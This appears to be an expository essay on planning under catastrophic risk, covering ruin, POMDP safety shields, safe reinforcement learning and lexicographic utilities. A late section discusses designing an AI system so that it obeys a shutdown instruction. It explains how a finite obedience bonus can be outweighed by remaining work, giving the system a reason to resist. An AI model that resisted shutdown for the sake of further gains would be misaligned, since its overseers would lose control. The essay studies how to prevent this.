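Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, has argued that society should refuse some risks whatever the expected benefit. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) applies this to "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler who has lost everything cannot return to the game, and an extinct species cannot come back. Mathematically, ruin is an absorbing barrier, so a process that reaches it stops there.

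As part of their case, they measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts. Destruction that lasts forever is then infinitely bad, and any positive probability of it outweighs every possible gain, because they assume gains are finite. This argument uses the same reasoning as the proposition and needs the same conditions.

The assumption that gains are finite is doubtful. If permanent harms are infinite because they never end, then permanent benefits, such as wiping out a disease, should be infinite too. When the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) discussed the principle on his blog, a reader suggested that genetically modified crops, which Taleb and colleagues want to restrict severely, might also have infinite benefits, or at least very large ones. Gelman thought it made sense to treat global risks like these differently from risks to individuals.

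Taleb and colleagues have a separate argument that doesn't require an infinite cost. Someone who takes a tiny risk of ruin and survives will see no reason not to take it again. If the person keeps taking it, ruin becomes practically certain. They conclude that we should treat total ruin as inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

If each exposure carries a probability q of ruin, independently of the others, the probability of surviving n of them is

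(1 − q)^n

| Probability of ruin per exposure, q | Survival after 100 | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |

A robot that accepts a risk of one in 1,000 on every trip will probably not last 1,000 trips, and it has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000. Approving each trip because 0.001 is a small number is a serious mistake.

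Averages across a group can obscure this. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, compares 100 people who each gamble at a casino with one person who gambles there for 100 days. If the 28th person goes bust, the 29th can still play, but a lone gambler who goes bust on day 28 can't play on day 29. Similarly, if 1,000 robots each make one trip at q = 0.001, about 999 of them will come back, but a single robot that makes all 1,000 trips has a 63 per cent chance of not surviving them.

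### Repetition still leaves q and n to estimate

The same formula shows why this argument cannot establish the sign-only rule. All three values of q in the table are positive, but the chance of surviving 5,000 exposures is 0.007 for one and 0.995 for another. When q is small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on the product of q and n, so an agent that knows only that q is positive cannot tell whether it is likely to survive.

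Ruin becomes certain in the long run if the exposures never end and q, the probability of ruin at each exposure, never falls. But if q starts at 0.001 and halves each time, the total probability of ruin stays below 0.002 however long the agent continues.

Whether the risks on different trips are independent matters just as much. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a passage contains a permanent shaft, which would destroy the robot on its first trip. A robot that returns from that trip knows the passage is safe. Before the first trip, its probability of surviving 5,000 trips is therefore 0.999. If it instead faced an independent risk of 0.001 on every trip, that probability would be 0.007, although the risk on the first trip would be the same.

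Losses from detours add up as well. The probability of ruin over n trips is at most nq, so entering every time has an expected loss of at most nqL, while taking the detour every time loses nc. If entering is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile n times, provided that L stays the same and includes everything the robot would have gained by surviving. Repetition can make L larger, because a robot with many trips ahead of it has more to lose, but L remains finite.

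In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb himself advises working out how much an activity, repeated at a given frequency, shortens the life of whoever does it. Riding a motorcycle once is a small risk, but riding one every day for years is a much larger one. This sensible test requires both q and n. With one trip a day at q = 0.001, the hazard would destroy the robot after about 2.7 years on average. At q = one in a million, the average is about 2,700 years, long after the robot would have worn out.

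In the same passage, Taleb says that long-lived firms want zero risk of ruin because they hope to survive for decades or a century. But a firm can have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 100 years with a yearly risk of ruin of about one in 10,000, so that goal doesn't require zero risk.

How much risk an agent can accept may also depend on how close it is to the barrier. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) models repeated bets that end if the bettor's wealth falls to a set level, the barrier. Far above it, the bettor can choose from a wide range of stakes and still be almost sure of surviving to the end of the run. Close to it, the chance of survival falls sharply as the stake rises. If two bettors stake the same 10 per cent and have the same luck, the one who starts closer to the barrier can be ruined while the other survives. The best stake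 depends on the distance to the barrier, so a bettor who knew only that ruin was possible could not work out how much to stake.

Taleb and colleagues don't consistently apply the sign-only rule, which would forbid any action with a nonzero probability of ruin. They ask for near-certainty, not complete certainty, that an action is safe, and they treat some risks as having practically no probability. They write that in some settings, a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not much to worry about. This is reasonable because even at the higher figure, one exposure every second for three billion years would add up to a probability of about one in ten trillion.

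They also restrict their principle to harm, such as human extinction, that could spread through a whole system. They don't apply it to someone crossing the road, because every human life ends eventually and one person's fatal mistake doesn't normally kill everyone else. The death of one primate from a snake bite would not count as ruin by this standard, so their principle would not require the primate to avoid the snake regardless of what it had to give up.

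## When can an agent plan safely from the set of possible states alone?

The sign-only rule followed from an infinite loss in a single decision. A robot that makes a long series of moves has a harder problem, because a harmless move can leave it with no safe way to continue. But in one well-studied kind of planning problem, the agent can ignore its probabilities and still find a safe plan, whenever one exists, from the set of states it might be in.

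### Zero risk and certain arrival

The problem is set in a POMDP, which formally consists of:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a takes the agent from state s to state s′;
- a finite set of observations, with a probability O(z | s) of observing z in state s;
- an initial belief, meaning a probability for each state the agent might start in.

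A policy chooses each action on the basis of the actions and observations so far.

A POMDP usually includes rewards as well. Junges and colleagues put a requirement in their place. The designer marks some states as bad and others as goals, and the policy must satisfy

Pr(ever entering a bad state) = 0 and Pr(eventually reaching a goal) = 1

A policy that does both from a given belief is winning, and a belief is winning if some policy wins from it.

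This may look like an extreme demand, but it can follow from ordinary finite costs. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs*, consider an agent that pays at least 1 for every step until it reaches its goal. If there is any positive probability that it never arrives, its expected total cost is infinite. Such an agent has to make sure of arriving before it can usefully compare costs. (This assumes that costs far in the future count in full and that the task has no time limit.)

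### Why the exact probabilities drop out

Junges and colleagues rely on a lemma: if two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is.

To see why, take any policy and any belief b. The policy's overall probability of harm is a weighted average:

Pr(harm from b) = sum over states s of b(s) × Pr(harm from s)

No term in the sum of b(s) × Pr(harm from s) can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. For a state in the support, b(s) is positive, so Pr(harm from s) must be zero. The sum therefore stays at zero when the weights change, as long as no state outside the support gets a positive weight. The same argument applies to the probability of never reaching the goal. A policy that wins from one belief therefore wins from every belief with the same support.

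The argument fails if the designer tolerates any risk. Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is 1 per cent, and a policy is safe in every possible state except one, where it always causes harm. The policy is acceptable if that state has a probability of 0.001, but not if it has a probability of 0.5.

This also means that ruling out states never turns a winning support into a losing one, because it only removes terms from the sum. But combining two winning supports can produce a losing one. For example, a robot that knows the shaft is in the left-hand passage can take the right-hand one, and vice versa. If the shaft could be in either passage and there is no other route, the robot has no winning policy.

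### Keeping the list up to date

When the agent takes action a and observes z, it can compute its new support B′ from its old support B:

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

The agent lists every state the action could lead to from any state in B, then crosses out those in which it could not have observed z. It needs to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are. The possible transitions form a graph, with an arrow from each state to every state that might come next.

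In the row of four squares from earlier, for example, the agent starts in square one, two or four. It tries to move east but can slip west, so it could end up in any of the four. It does not see the goal, so it can rule out square three, which leaves one, two and four again.

An update that needs no probabilities is useful when the probabilities are hard to measure. For example, a manufacturer may know that a robot's wheels can slip, but not how often.

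### The one-way door

Suppose the robot's passage now lies behind a one-way door. The robot is in a hall, where it can take the detour, take a sensor reading, or go through the door into a lobby. From the lobby it can only wait or enter the passage, which leads to the far side if it is clear and to the bottom of a shaft if it is not. The sensor is sometimes wrong, whether or not the passage is clear.

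Now compare two beliefs. In one, the passage is clear with probability 0.999 and has a shaft with probability 0.001. In the other, each has probability 0.5. The support is the same, so the same actions are safe:

| Action in the hall | Where it leads | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | The far side | Yes |
| Take a sensor reading | The hall, with a shaft still possible | Yes, because the detour is still available |
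| Go through the door | The lobby, with a shaft still possible | No |

The door itself cannot hurt the robot, but if there is a shaft, the lobby is a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. With L at 100 and c at 10, a robot that maximised expected utility would go through the door if the probability of a shaft were 0.001 and take the detour if it were 0.5.

A winning region is a set of winning supports. The largest one in this example contains every support in the hall and the far side, but in the lobby it contains only the support in which the passage is certainly clear. The robot could therefore use the door after a "clear" reading from a perfect sensor, because that reading would rule out a shaft.

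Engineers can use a winning region to build a shield, a component that blocks any action that could break the safety requirement. The shield allows an action only if every support the action could lead to is in the region. Engineers can compute the region in advance, so the shield only has to track the support and check each action while the robot is running. The region depends on the graph and not on the rewards, so the same shield works for agents with different tasks, provided the bad states and goals are the same.

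If the shield uses the largest winning region, it doesn't block anything useful. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a policy with any chance of taking a blocked action cannot be winning, and that every winning support has at least one allowed action.

But a shield cannot make the robot finish its task, because the robot could stay in the hall taking readings forever. Junges and colleagues show that the robot will reach the goal with probability one if it keeps giving every allowed action some chance. For example, if it tosses a coin each time to choose between another reading and the detour, it will take the detour on its second move, on average.

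### Almost surely and surely

The coin could come up "take another reading" every time, but the probability of this endless sequence is zero. Mathematicians therefore say that the robot reaches its goal almost surely. It would reach the goal surely only if it arrived in every possible sequence of events.

Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The probability that the agent still hasn't arrived after n attempts is (1/2)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so repeating this action succeeds almost surely. The second also reaches the goal half the time but otherwise traps the agent for good. A planner that required sure success would have to reject both.

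In a finite POMDP, if an agent has zero probability of entering a bad state, it cannot enter one. Entering a bad state takes a finite number of moves, and every finite sequence that can happen has a positive probability. The radium atom was different because it could decay at any instant, whereas a POMDP moves in separate steps.

Almost-sure arrival can take longer than any real robot would last. Chatterjee and colleagues describe an agent that starts at the beginning of one of several loops and doesn't know which. All the squares look the same, and the agent can reach its goal only by pressing a button on the last square of its loop. Pressing it anywhere else is fatal, so the agent must keep moving until it would be on the last square whichever loop it is in. If the loops have 2, 3, 5 and 7 squares, this takes 209 moves. Each move has an even chance of sending the agent back to the start,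 and so does pressing the button at the right time. An attempt therefore succeeds with a probability of one in 2^210, or less than one in 10^63, even though the problem has only 20 states and the agent has a winning policy.

### Can an agent get close to certainty without reaching it?

Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revelations* that if a finite POMDP has policies that are 99 per cent safe, 99.9 per cent safe, and so on, with no limit below 100 per cent, then it also has a policy that is perfectly safe.

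They start by supposing that no policy is perfectly safe. Then whatever the agent does, some possible sequence of events leads to a bad state. The proof shows that there is always such a sequence with at most 2^n − 1 moves, where n is the number of states, because that is how many different supports there can be. If β is the smallest positive probability in the model, that sequence has a probability of at least

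β^(2^n − 1)

Every policy has at least this much risk, so no policy can stay safe with probability greater than one minus that amount. If policies can get as close to perfect safety as we like, there is no such minimum risk, and one of them must be perfectly safe.

With three states and β at 0.1, the minimum is one in ten million. With ten states, it is 10^−1023. No amount of testing could distinguish that from zero, so a designer who wants no risk has to show from the graph that the risk is zero.

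The same is not true of reaching a goal. In the tiger problem, suppose that listening is free, the tiger's door is fatal, and the agent must open the other door with probability one. By listening long enough, the agent can bring its probability of choosing correctly as close to one as it likes. But the probability can never be exactly one, because any series of sounds could occur with the tiger behind either door, so there is no winning policy. If the agent only had to avoid the tiger, it could listen forever and be perfectly safe.

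Belly and colleagues change the problem so that 5 per cent of the time, listening produces a sound that could only come from the tiger's position. The agent now has a winning policy, which is to keep listening until it hears that sound, after 20 attempts on average, and then open the right door.

An algorithm can determine, for any POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with probability one, but no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether policies can reach it with probability arbitrarily close to one.

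### Goals that need more than the support

An agent that tracks only the set of possible states cannot meet some requirements, even though the required probability is one. In another of Belly and colleagues' examples, an agent plays an endless series of rounds. In each round it must eventually act on a guess about which of two states it is in, and the longer it waits, the more likely it is to be right. It has to be right infinitely often and wrong only a finite number of times.

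The agent can do this by waiting longer in each round, so that its probability of a mistake is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is then 1, so the agent almost surely makes only finitely many. But its support contains the same two states every time it acts, so an agent that looked only at the support could not distinguish a round with a 1/2 chance of a mistake from one with a one-in-a-million chance.

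The lemma about beliefs with the same support still holds here, because the weighted-average argument applies to any requirement that must hold with probability one. But planning each later move from the support alone no longer works. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) deals with a broad class of such goals, written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what should happen over time. It still uses supports, but adds a check that a single policy wins from every state in the support.

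### How many supports are there?

A set of n states has 2^n − 1 nonempty subsets, and each could be a support. That is 1,023 for 10 states and about a billion for 30. Observations rule out many of them, because the agent never confuses states that always look different, but the number that remain can still grow exponentially with n.

*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) shows that deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve the problem in time that grows exponentially with the size of the POMDP, but provably no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

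Many practical cases are easier. Junges and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A simple policy chooses each action from the current observation alone, and they use the solver to find one that wins from a support they haven't yet covered. They then add this policy as a "shortcut" that later policies can switch to.

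A small maze illustrates this. Three corridors that look identical run south from a top row. The middle one leads to the goal and the outer ones lead to traps. An agent in an outer corridor must go north, but once it reaches the middle corridor it must go south, so no simple policy works from an outer corridor. A simple policy does work from the corners of the top row. An agent in an outer corridor can use that policy as a shortcut by going north once and then following it.

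Their program also saves memory by storing only the largest winning supports, since every smaller support inside one of these is winning too.

Junges and colleagues tested the SAT method on 12 problems in which a robot moves around a grid, with between 350,000 and 7.7 × 10^25 supports each. It finished all 12 on one core of a laptop, taking between 2 and 753 seconds per problem. A standard model checker that worked directly on the supports solved only three within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. The SAT method can miss some winning supports, which would make a shield stricter than necessary, but it never labels a losing support as winning.

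### Shields for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Without a shield, it has to make dangerous moves to find out that they are dangerous. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents on six grid problems with and without a shield. The table gives results for one learning algorithm, averaged over the problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and an agent could break the safety requirement at most once per episode.

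| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Agents that learned with the shield and lost it gradually picked up most, but not all, of its safe behaviour. Only the agents that kept the shield had a guarantee of safety.

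Telling an agent which states it might be in was not enough to make it safe. In a maze with hidden traps, one unshielded agent estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733. It went south, although this was risky from some of the squares it might have been in, and soon hit a trap.

The shield often helped agents learn faster too. An agent moving at random in that maze crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it discovered the reward early.

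In other problems, the shield helped little or made the agent do worse. When the agent had to evade a robot, the shield blocked moves that had only a very low probability of a collision, which barely improved the agent's rewards. When a rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel, unshielded agents did better if episodes were very short, because they risked running out. This is the drawback of the sign-only rule again, since a shield based on supports treats a very unlikely collision the same as a likely one. Other designs use more numerical information. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a stated level of risk, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) works with ranges of probabilities.

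The guarantee also depends on the graph's accuracy. If the shield only has to keep the agent out of bad states, Carr and colleagues show that the graph can include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. If the shield must also keep the goal within reach, they require the exact graph, because a transition that never happens could make the goal seem reachable when it isn't.

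Large problems remain difficult because of the number of supports. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide a problem into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a shield for each. The agent may then take an action only if all the shields allow it. Some of their computing times were:

| Problem | States | One shield | Several smaller shields |
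|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Maze with traps, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 seconds | 1,504 seconds |
| Evading a robot, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 seconds | 213 seconds |
| Intercepting a robot, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 seconds |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones, but the largest state count they report for it is 49,235, about five times the 10,368 states in the largest problem they solved with a single shield. They also solved one problem whose full model was too large to build.

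Agents with the smaller shields never broke the safety requirement. During learning they succeeded in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for agents with a single shield, but after learning both groups succeeded in 95 per cent.

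## What should the agent do when every option carries some risk?

A shield works only if the agent has a perfectly safe action to fall back on. Suppose the robot has none. Its detour now crosses a loading bay, where a forklift has a 0.001 chance of destroying it, and the passage has a 0.999 chance of containing a shaft. If destruction has an infinite cost,

EU(detour) = 0.001 × (−∞) + 0.999 × (−10) = −∞

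EU(passage) = 0.999 × (−∞) + 0.001 × 0 = −∞

The two actions tie, so a robot that maximises expected utility may take either. It may also waste half its battery before setting off, because subtracting a finite amount from −∞ leaves −∞. If L were one million, the actions would not tie, because the expected loss would be about 1,010 for the detour and 999,000 for the passage.

### The mixed-strategy objection

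Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager, where the infinity is a reward. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) argues that the wager is invalid even if we grant all of Pascal's premises. Betting on God only if a coin lands heads has infinite expected utility, and so does betting on God only if a die lands on six or a particular lottery ticket wins. Hájek calls these mixed strategies because each gives some probability to betting for God and the rest to betting against.

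He then extends the argument to everything a person might do. Someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer still has some chance of eventually betting on God, so going for a beer has infinite expected utility too. Every action ties for best, so there is no point in deliberating.

If a harm is infinitely bad, all the actions that risk it tie for worst. This isn't a problem as long as the agent also has a risk-free option. But many philosophers hold that a rational agent should give positive probability to anything that is logically possible. A robot that followed this advice and treated its own destruction as infinitely bad would give some probability to being destroyed whatever it did, so all its actions would tie.

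Hájek traces both the wager's strength and its failure to its insensitivity to the exact probability. Any nonzero p multiplied by infinity is infinite, so the robot could ignore the size of p, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.999. Hájek and Jackson find this absurd, since a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward is clearly better than a 0.1 chance. They argue that probability should matter more when the stakes are higher.

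In 1994, the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking ties by choosing the action most likely to win the prize. For harms, that means choosing the action least likely to cause the catastrophe. Hájek finds the principle plausible but points out that it doesn't follow from expected utility theory and has to be added to it.

He also describes ways of changing the utilities that remove the need for a tie-breaker. One is to give every outcome two values, "heavenly" and "earthly", and let any gain in expected heavenly value outrank any amount of earthly value. This is a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on one criterion and uses the next only to break ties. Another is to give salvation a finite utility large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence a positive probability. Planning researchers apply both repairs to harms.

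### The safest way up Everest

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, study agents that try to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. A Markov decision process (MDP) is like a POMDP except that the agent can see which state it is in. Their example of an unavoidable risk is climbing Mount Everest. Every route could kill the climbers, and if they assign death an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost.

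Kolobov and colleagues therefore score each policy with two numbers, its probability of reaching the goal and the average cost of the attempts that succeed. They rank policies lexicographically, with the probability first. Here are three made-up routes:

| Route | Probability of reaching the summit | Average cost of a successful climb |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.95 | 40 |
| East | 0.95 | 30 |
| South | 0.94 | 5 |

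The expedition should take the east route. The south route is far cheaper, but it is slightly less likely to succeed, so its lower cost doesn't affect the choice.

This criterion treats every failure to reach the goal alike. A climber who stays at home survives but never reaches the summit, so staying at home ranks below even the most dangerous route. If survival matters most, the designer has to make it the goal.

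Their algorithm has two stages. In the first, it finds P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s. This is 1 at the goal, and elsewhere it satisfies

P*(s) = max over actions a of [ sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′) ]

The algorithm starts from a guess and recalculates the right-hand side until the values stop changing. This can produce a wrong answer if the agent can wait. Suppose it can either wait or take a route that succeeds with probability 0.9. The correct value is 0.9, but 0.95 and 1 also satisfy the equation, because waiting preserves whatever value the algorithm has assigned. The algorithm therefore also has to look for loops like waiting and correct the values they preserve.

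In the second stage, it discards dead ends and all actions that fall short of P*, then looks for the cheapest policy that uses only the remaining actions. Since only successful attempts count towards the cost, it replaces each transition probability with

P(s′ | s, a) × P*(s′) / P*(s)

which is the probability of that transition given that the agent eventually succeeds. Suppose climbers meet good weather half the time, with a 0.9 chance of reaching the summit, and bad weather half the time, with a 0.7 chance. Their overall chance is 0.8. Of the climbs that succeed, 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 56 per cent, had good weather. If the climb costs 10 in good weather and 20 in bad, a successful climb costs about 14.4 on average, compared with 15 for all attempts.

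### Close risks need precise estimates

When the robot had a risk-free option and catastrophe was infinitely bad, it needed to know only whether each action's probability of catastrophe was zero. Without a risk-free option, it has to know which action has the lowest probability. That is easy if the risks are 0.001 and 0.999, but if they are close, treating catastrophe as infinitely bad can require far more precise estimates than treating it as finitely bad.

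Suppose two routes have risks of 0.0010 and 0.0011. The robot's designers would need about 840,000 trials of each route to tell the risks apart by experiment, with a difference of twice the standard error. If the loss L were 10,000, they might not need those trials. The difference in expected loss would be only 1, so if one route were worse by 10 in other respects, the robot should take the other. The designers would need to establish only that the two risks differed by less than 0.001.

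The agent also can no longer plan using only the set of possible states. If the robot has to use one of two passages, and exactly one of them contains a shaft, it should take the passage less likely to contain it. The set of possible states is the same whether the left-hand passage has a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of containing the shaft.

Sensor readings, which had no value when the robot could always take a safe detour, now reduce its risk. Suppose each reading adds 1 to the robot's loss, favours one of the passages and is right 85 per cent of the time. If L is one billion, the robot should stop by the time one passage is 12 readings ahead, because its expected loss from crossing is then about 0.9, less than the 1 that another reading would add. If L is infinite, waiting for a longer lead is always better, so the robot has no best policy. If it keeps postponing its choice, it will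 never cross.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that a best policy always exists in their problems, where there are finitely many states and the agent can see its current state.

### How large must a finite penalty be?

Some failures cause only a limited loss. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have a ticket. They can hire a business jet or take a much cheaper flight with a connection they might miss. Missing the concert would cost them only the price of the ticket, so they should take the cheaper flight.

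For problems like this, Kolobov and colleagues assign a finite penalty, D, to reaching a dead end, which plays the same role as L. They also let the agent give up in any state and take the penalty D. Without this option, a state with a small chance of success could have a higher expected cost than a dead end, because the agent might incur large costs pursuing that chance and then incur D as well.

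They give an example with three states: a start, a goal and a dead end. A risky action costs 1 and leads to the goal or the dead end with equal probability. A safe action costs 3 and always leads to the goal. With D at 4, the risky action has an expected cost of

1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3

so the two actions tie, although one fails half the time and the other never does. If D is above 4, the agent should take the safe action. If D is between 2 and 4, it should take the risky one, and below 2 it should give up at once.

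In general, suppose option 1 costs c1 and has a probability p1 of reaching a dead end, and option 2 is cheaper but riskier, with cost c2 and probability p2. They are equally good when c1 + p1 × D = c2 + p2 × D, which gives

D = (c1 − c2) / (p2 − p1)

For the three-state example, this is (3 − 1) / (0.5 − 0) = 4. If option 1 has no risk, the formula is the threshold p* = c/L rearranged. If both are risky, what matters is the difference between their risks. When the safer option costs 10 more, the penalty has to exceed these values before the agent chooses it:

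| Difference in risk | Penalty at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 10 million |
| One in a billion | 10 billion |

As the two risks converge, the required penalty grows without limit. But in any one problem with finitely many states and actions, only finitely many policies always choose the same action in the same state. Any two of these policies with different risks therefore differ by at least some fixed amount, and a large enough finite D makes the agent prefer the safest ones. In Theorem 7, Kolobov and colleagues make the stronger claim that above some finite penalty, the best policies are exactly the same as with an infinite one.

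That claim holds for the choice between more and less risky policies, but it can fail when two policies are equally safe. With a finite penalty, the cost of failed attempts counts as well as the cost of successful ones. Suppose one route always costs 6 and succeeds half the time. Another costs 10 in good weather, when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 1 in bad weather, when it succeeds one time in ten. If good and bad weather are equally common, both routes succeed half the time. The second costs 5.5 on average across all attempts but 9.1 across successful ones. An agent with a finite penalty should choose the second route however large D is, because D adds the same amount to the average cost of both. Under the infinite-penalty criterion, the agent should choose the first, because it costs less across successful attempts.

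Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove a more careful version, in which a large enough penalty makes the agent prefer the policy with the higher probability of success, or the lower-cost policy if both are certain to succeed. They also prove that no single penalty D works for every problem. A designer can find a large enough penalty for one building, but it may be too small for another building where the risks of two routes are closer together.

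Kolobov and colleagues compared finite and infinite penalties for dead ends on 21 problems from planning competitions, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. In every case, a penalty of 500 produced a policy that was also best under the infinite-penalty criterion, and the program found it at least ten times faster. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by no more than a factor of 1.5. This stability depended on methods that recognised most dead ends immediately, without which the program took orders of magnitude longer.

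The infinite version is slower than the finite version because it has to prove what the highest probability of success is. The difference was largest when the agent could avoid every dead end.

Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, though they say a good value is usually easy to guess. By the formula, their choice of 500 is large enough only if safer policies reduce the risk enough relative to their extra cost. For example, if a safer policy costs 10 more than a riskier one, the agent will choose it only if it reduces the risk by more than 0.02.

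Too small a penalty can make an agent choose a policy that is worse in every respect its owner cares about. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (2026), compare a safe route that always costs 20 with a risky one that succeeds only 40 per cent of the time and costs 25 when it does. Failures on the risky route happen early, after a cost of only 5. With a penalty of 10, its expected cost is

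0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19

so the agent should take it, although it is both less reliable and slower. Any penalty above about 11.7 corrects this.

*Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) still uses a finite penalty in a program that learns by trial and error. It reports that the program reaches its goals reliably at low cost.

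### Why the agent should compare the sizes of its risks

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives "choose the lowest risk" from rules about rational preference, so the principle is more than a convenient way to break ties.

The argument starts from the four postulates of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence requires that if the agent prefers one option to another, it still does when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

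Treating an outcome as infinitely bad violates continuity. Suppose A is the robot finishing its task early, B is finishing late and C is destruction. Any gamble between A and C with a positive chance of destruction is worse than B, and one with no chance of destruction is just A, which is better than B, so no gamble between them is exactly as good as B. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the other three postulates can still maximise expected utility, but its utilities may have to be lists of numbers that it compares lexicographically.

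Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with an axiom called Safety First when catastrophe is involved. Under this axiom, any option with a positive chance of catastrophe is worse than any option with none. This is the sign-only rule, and it leaves open how to rank two risky options, which the independence axiom determines.

Suppose one option has a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and another has a 30 per cent risk. We can describe both as causing a catastrophe in the same 20 per cent of cases. In the other 80 per cent, the first option is safe, while the second has a one in eight chance of catastrophe. By Safety First, the first option is better in those cases. By independence, the 20 per cent that the options share makes no difference, so the first option is better overall. The same argument shows that the less risky of any two options is better. If the risks are equal, the agent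 should choose whichever option is better if no catastrophe occurs.

Suppose an agent follows the sign-only rule when it has a safe option. If its preferences also satisfy independence, it must compare the sizes of its risks when every option carries some risk. Treating all positive risks as tied at −∞ violates independence.

Two numbers per outcome are enough to represent these preferences. A safe outcome with ordinary utility u gets (0, u), and a catastrophe gets (−1, 0). The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of catastrophe. If the robot has a 0.001 chance of destruction and otherwise gets a utility of 5, its expected utility is (−0.001, 4.995).

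For agents that make a series of decisions, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single fixed, non-random rule can be best from every starting state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Their proof requires later events to count for less on both criteria. But in their account of safety, a catastrophe counts in full whenever it happens, so the proof doesn't directly cover that account.

### Obeying an instruction to shut down

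In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) arrive at lexicographic utilities because they want an AI system to shut down when a person tells it to, even if it could do more useful work by staying on.

A designer could add a bonus to the system's utility for obeying, but the bonus has to be larger than anything the system could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 50 is enough when there are four tasks left but not when there are six. Since the number of tasks has no fixed limit, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus creates a tie again, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 2. The system then has no reason to do its work well while it obeys.

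With a lexicographic utility, the system compares actions by obedience first and uses the value of its work to choose among the obedient ones, so the number of tasks no longer matters.

This works well because, in their model, each action either obeys the instruction or doesn't. Many actions tie on obedience, so the system can choose the most useful of them. When the first criterion is a probability, exact ties may be rare, in which case the agent rarely uses the second criterion. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if "do not kill" came first, a robot might refuse to drive anywhere, because driving always carries some chance of killing someone. They consider an instruction to shut down easier to handle because its meaning is clear and engineers can plan for its consequences.

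### Any reduction in risk outranks any saving

Freire and Delgado make the objection about driving precise by proving that, under the lexicographic criterion, an agent may accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small increase in its probability of success.

One example is a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. They can walk upstream and then swim, or walk 10,000 metres to a bridge. Each attempt to swim one square across has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding and a 20 per cent chance that the current carries the swimmer one square towards the waterfall. If the river is ten squares wide and the swimmer starts 50 squares above the waterfall, the chance of going over it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The lexicographic criterion still requires the person to walk to the bridge.

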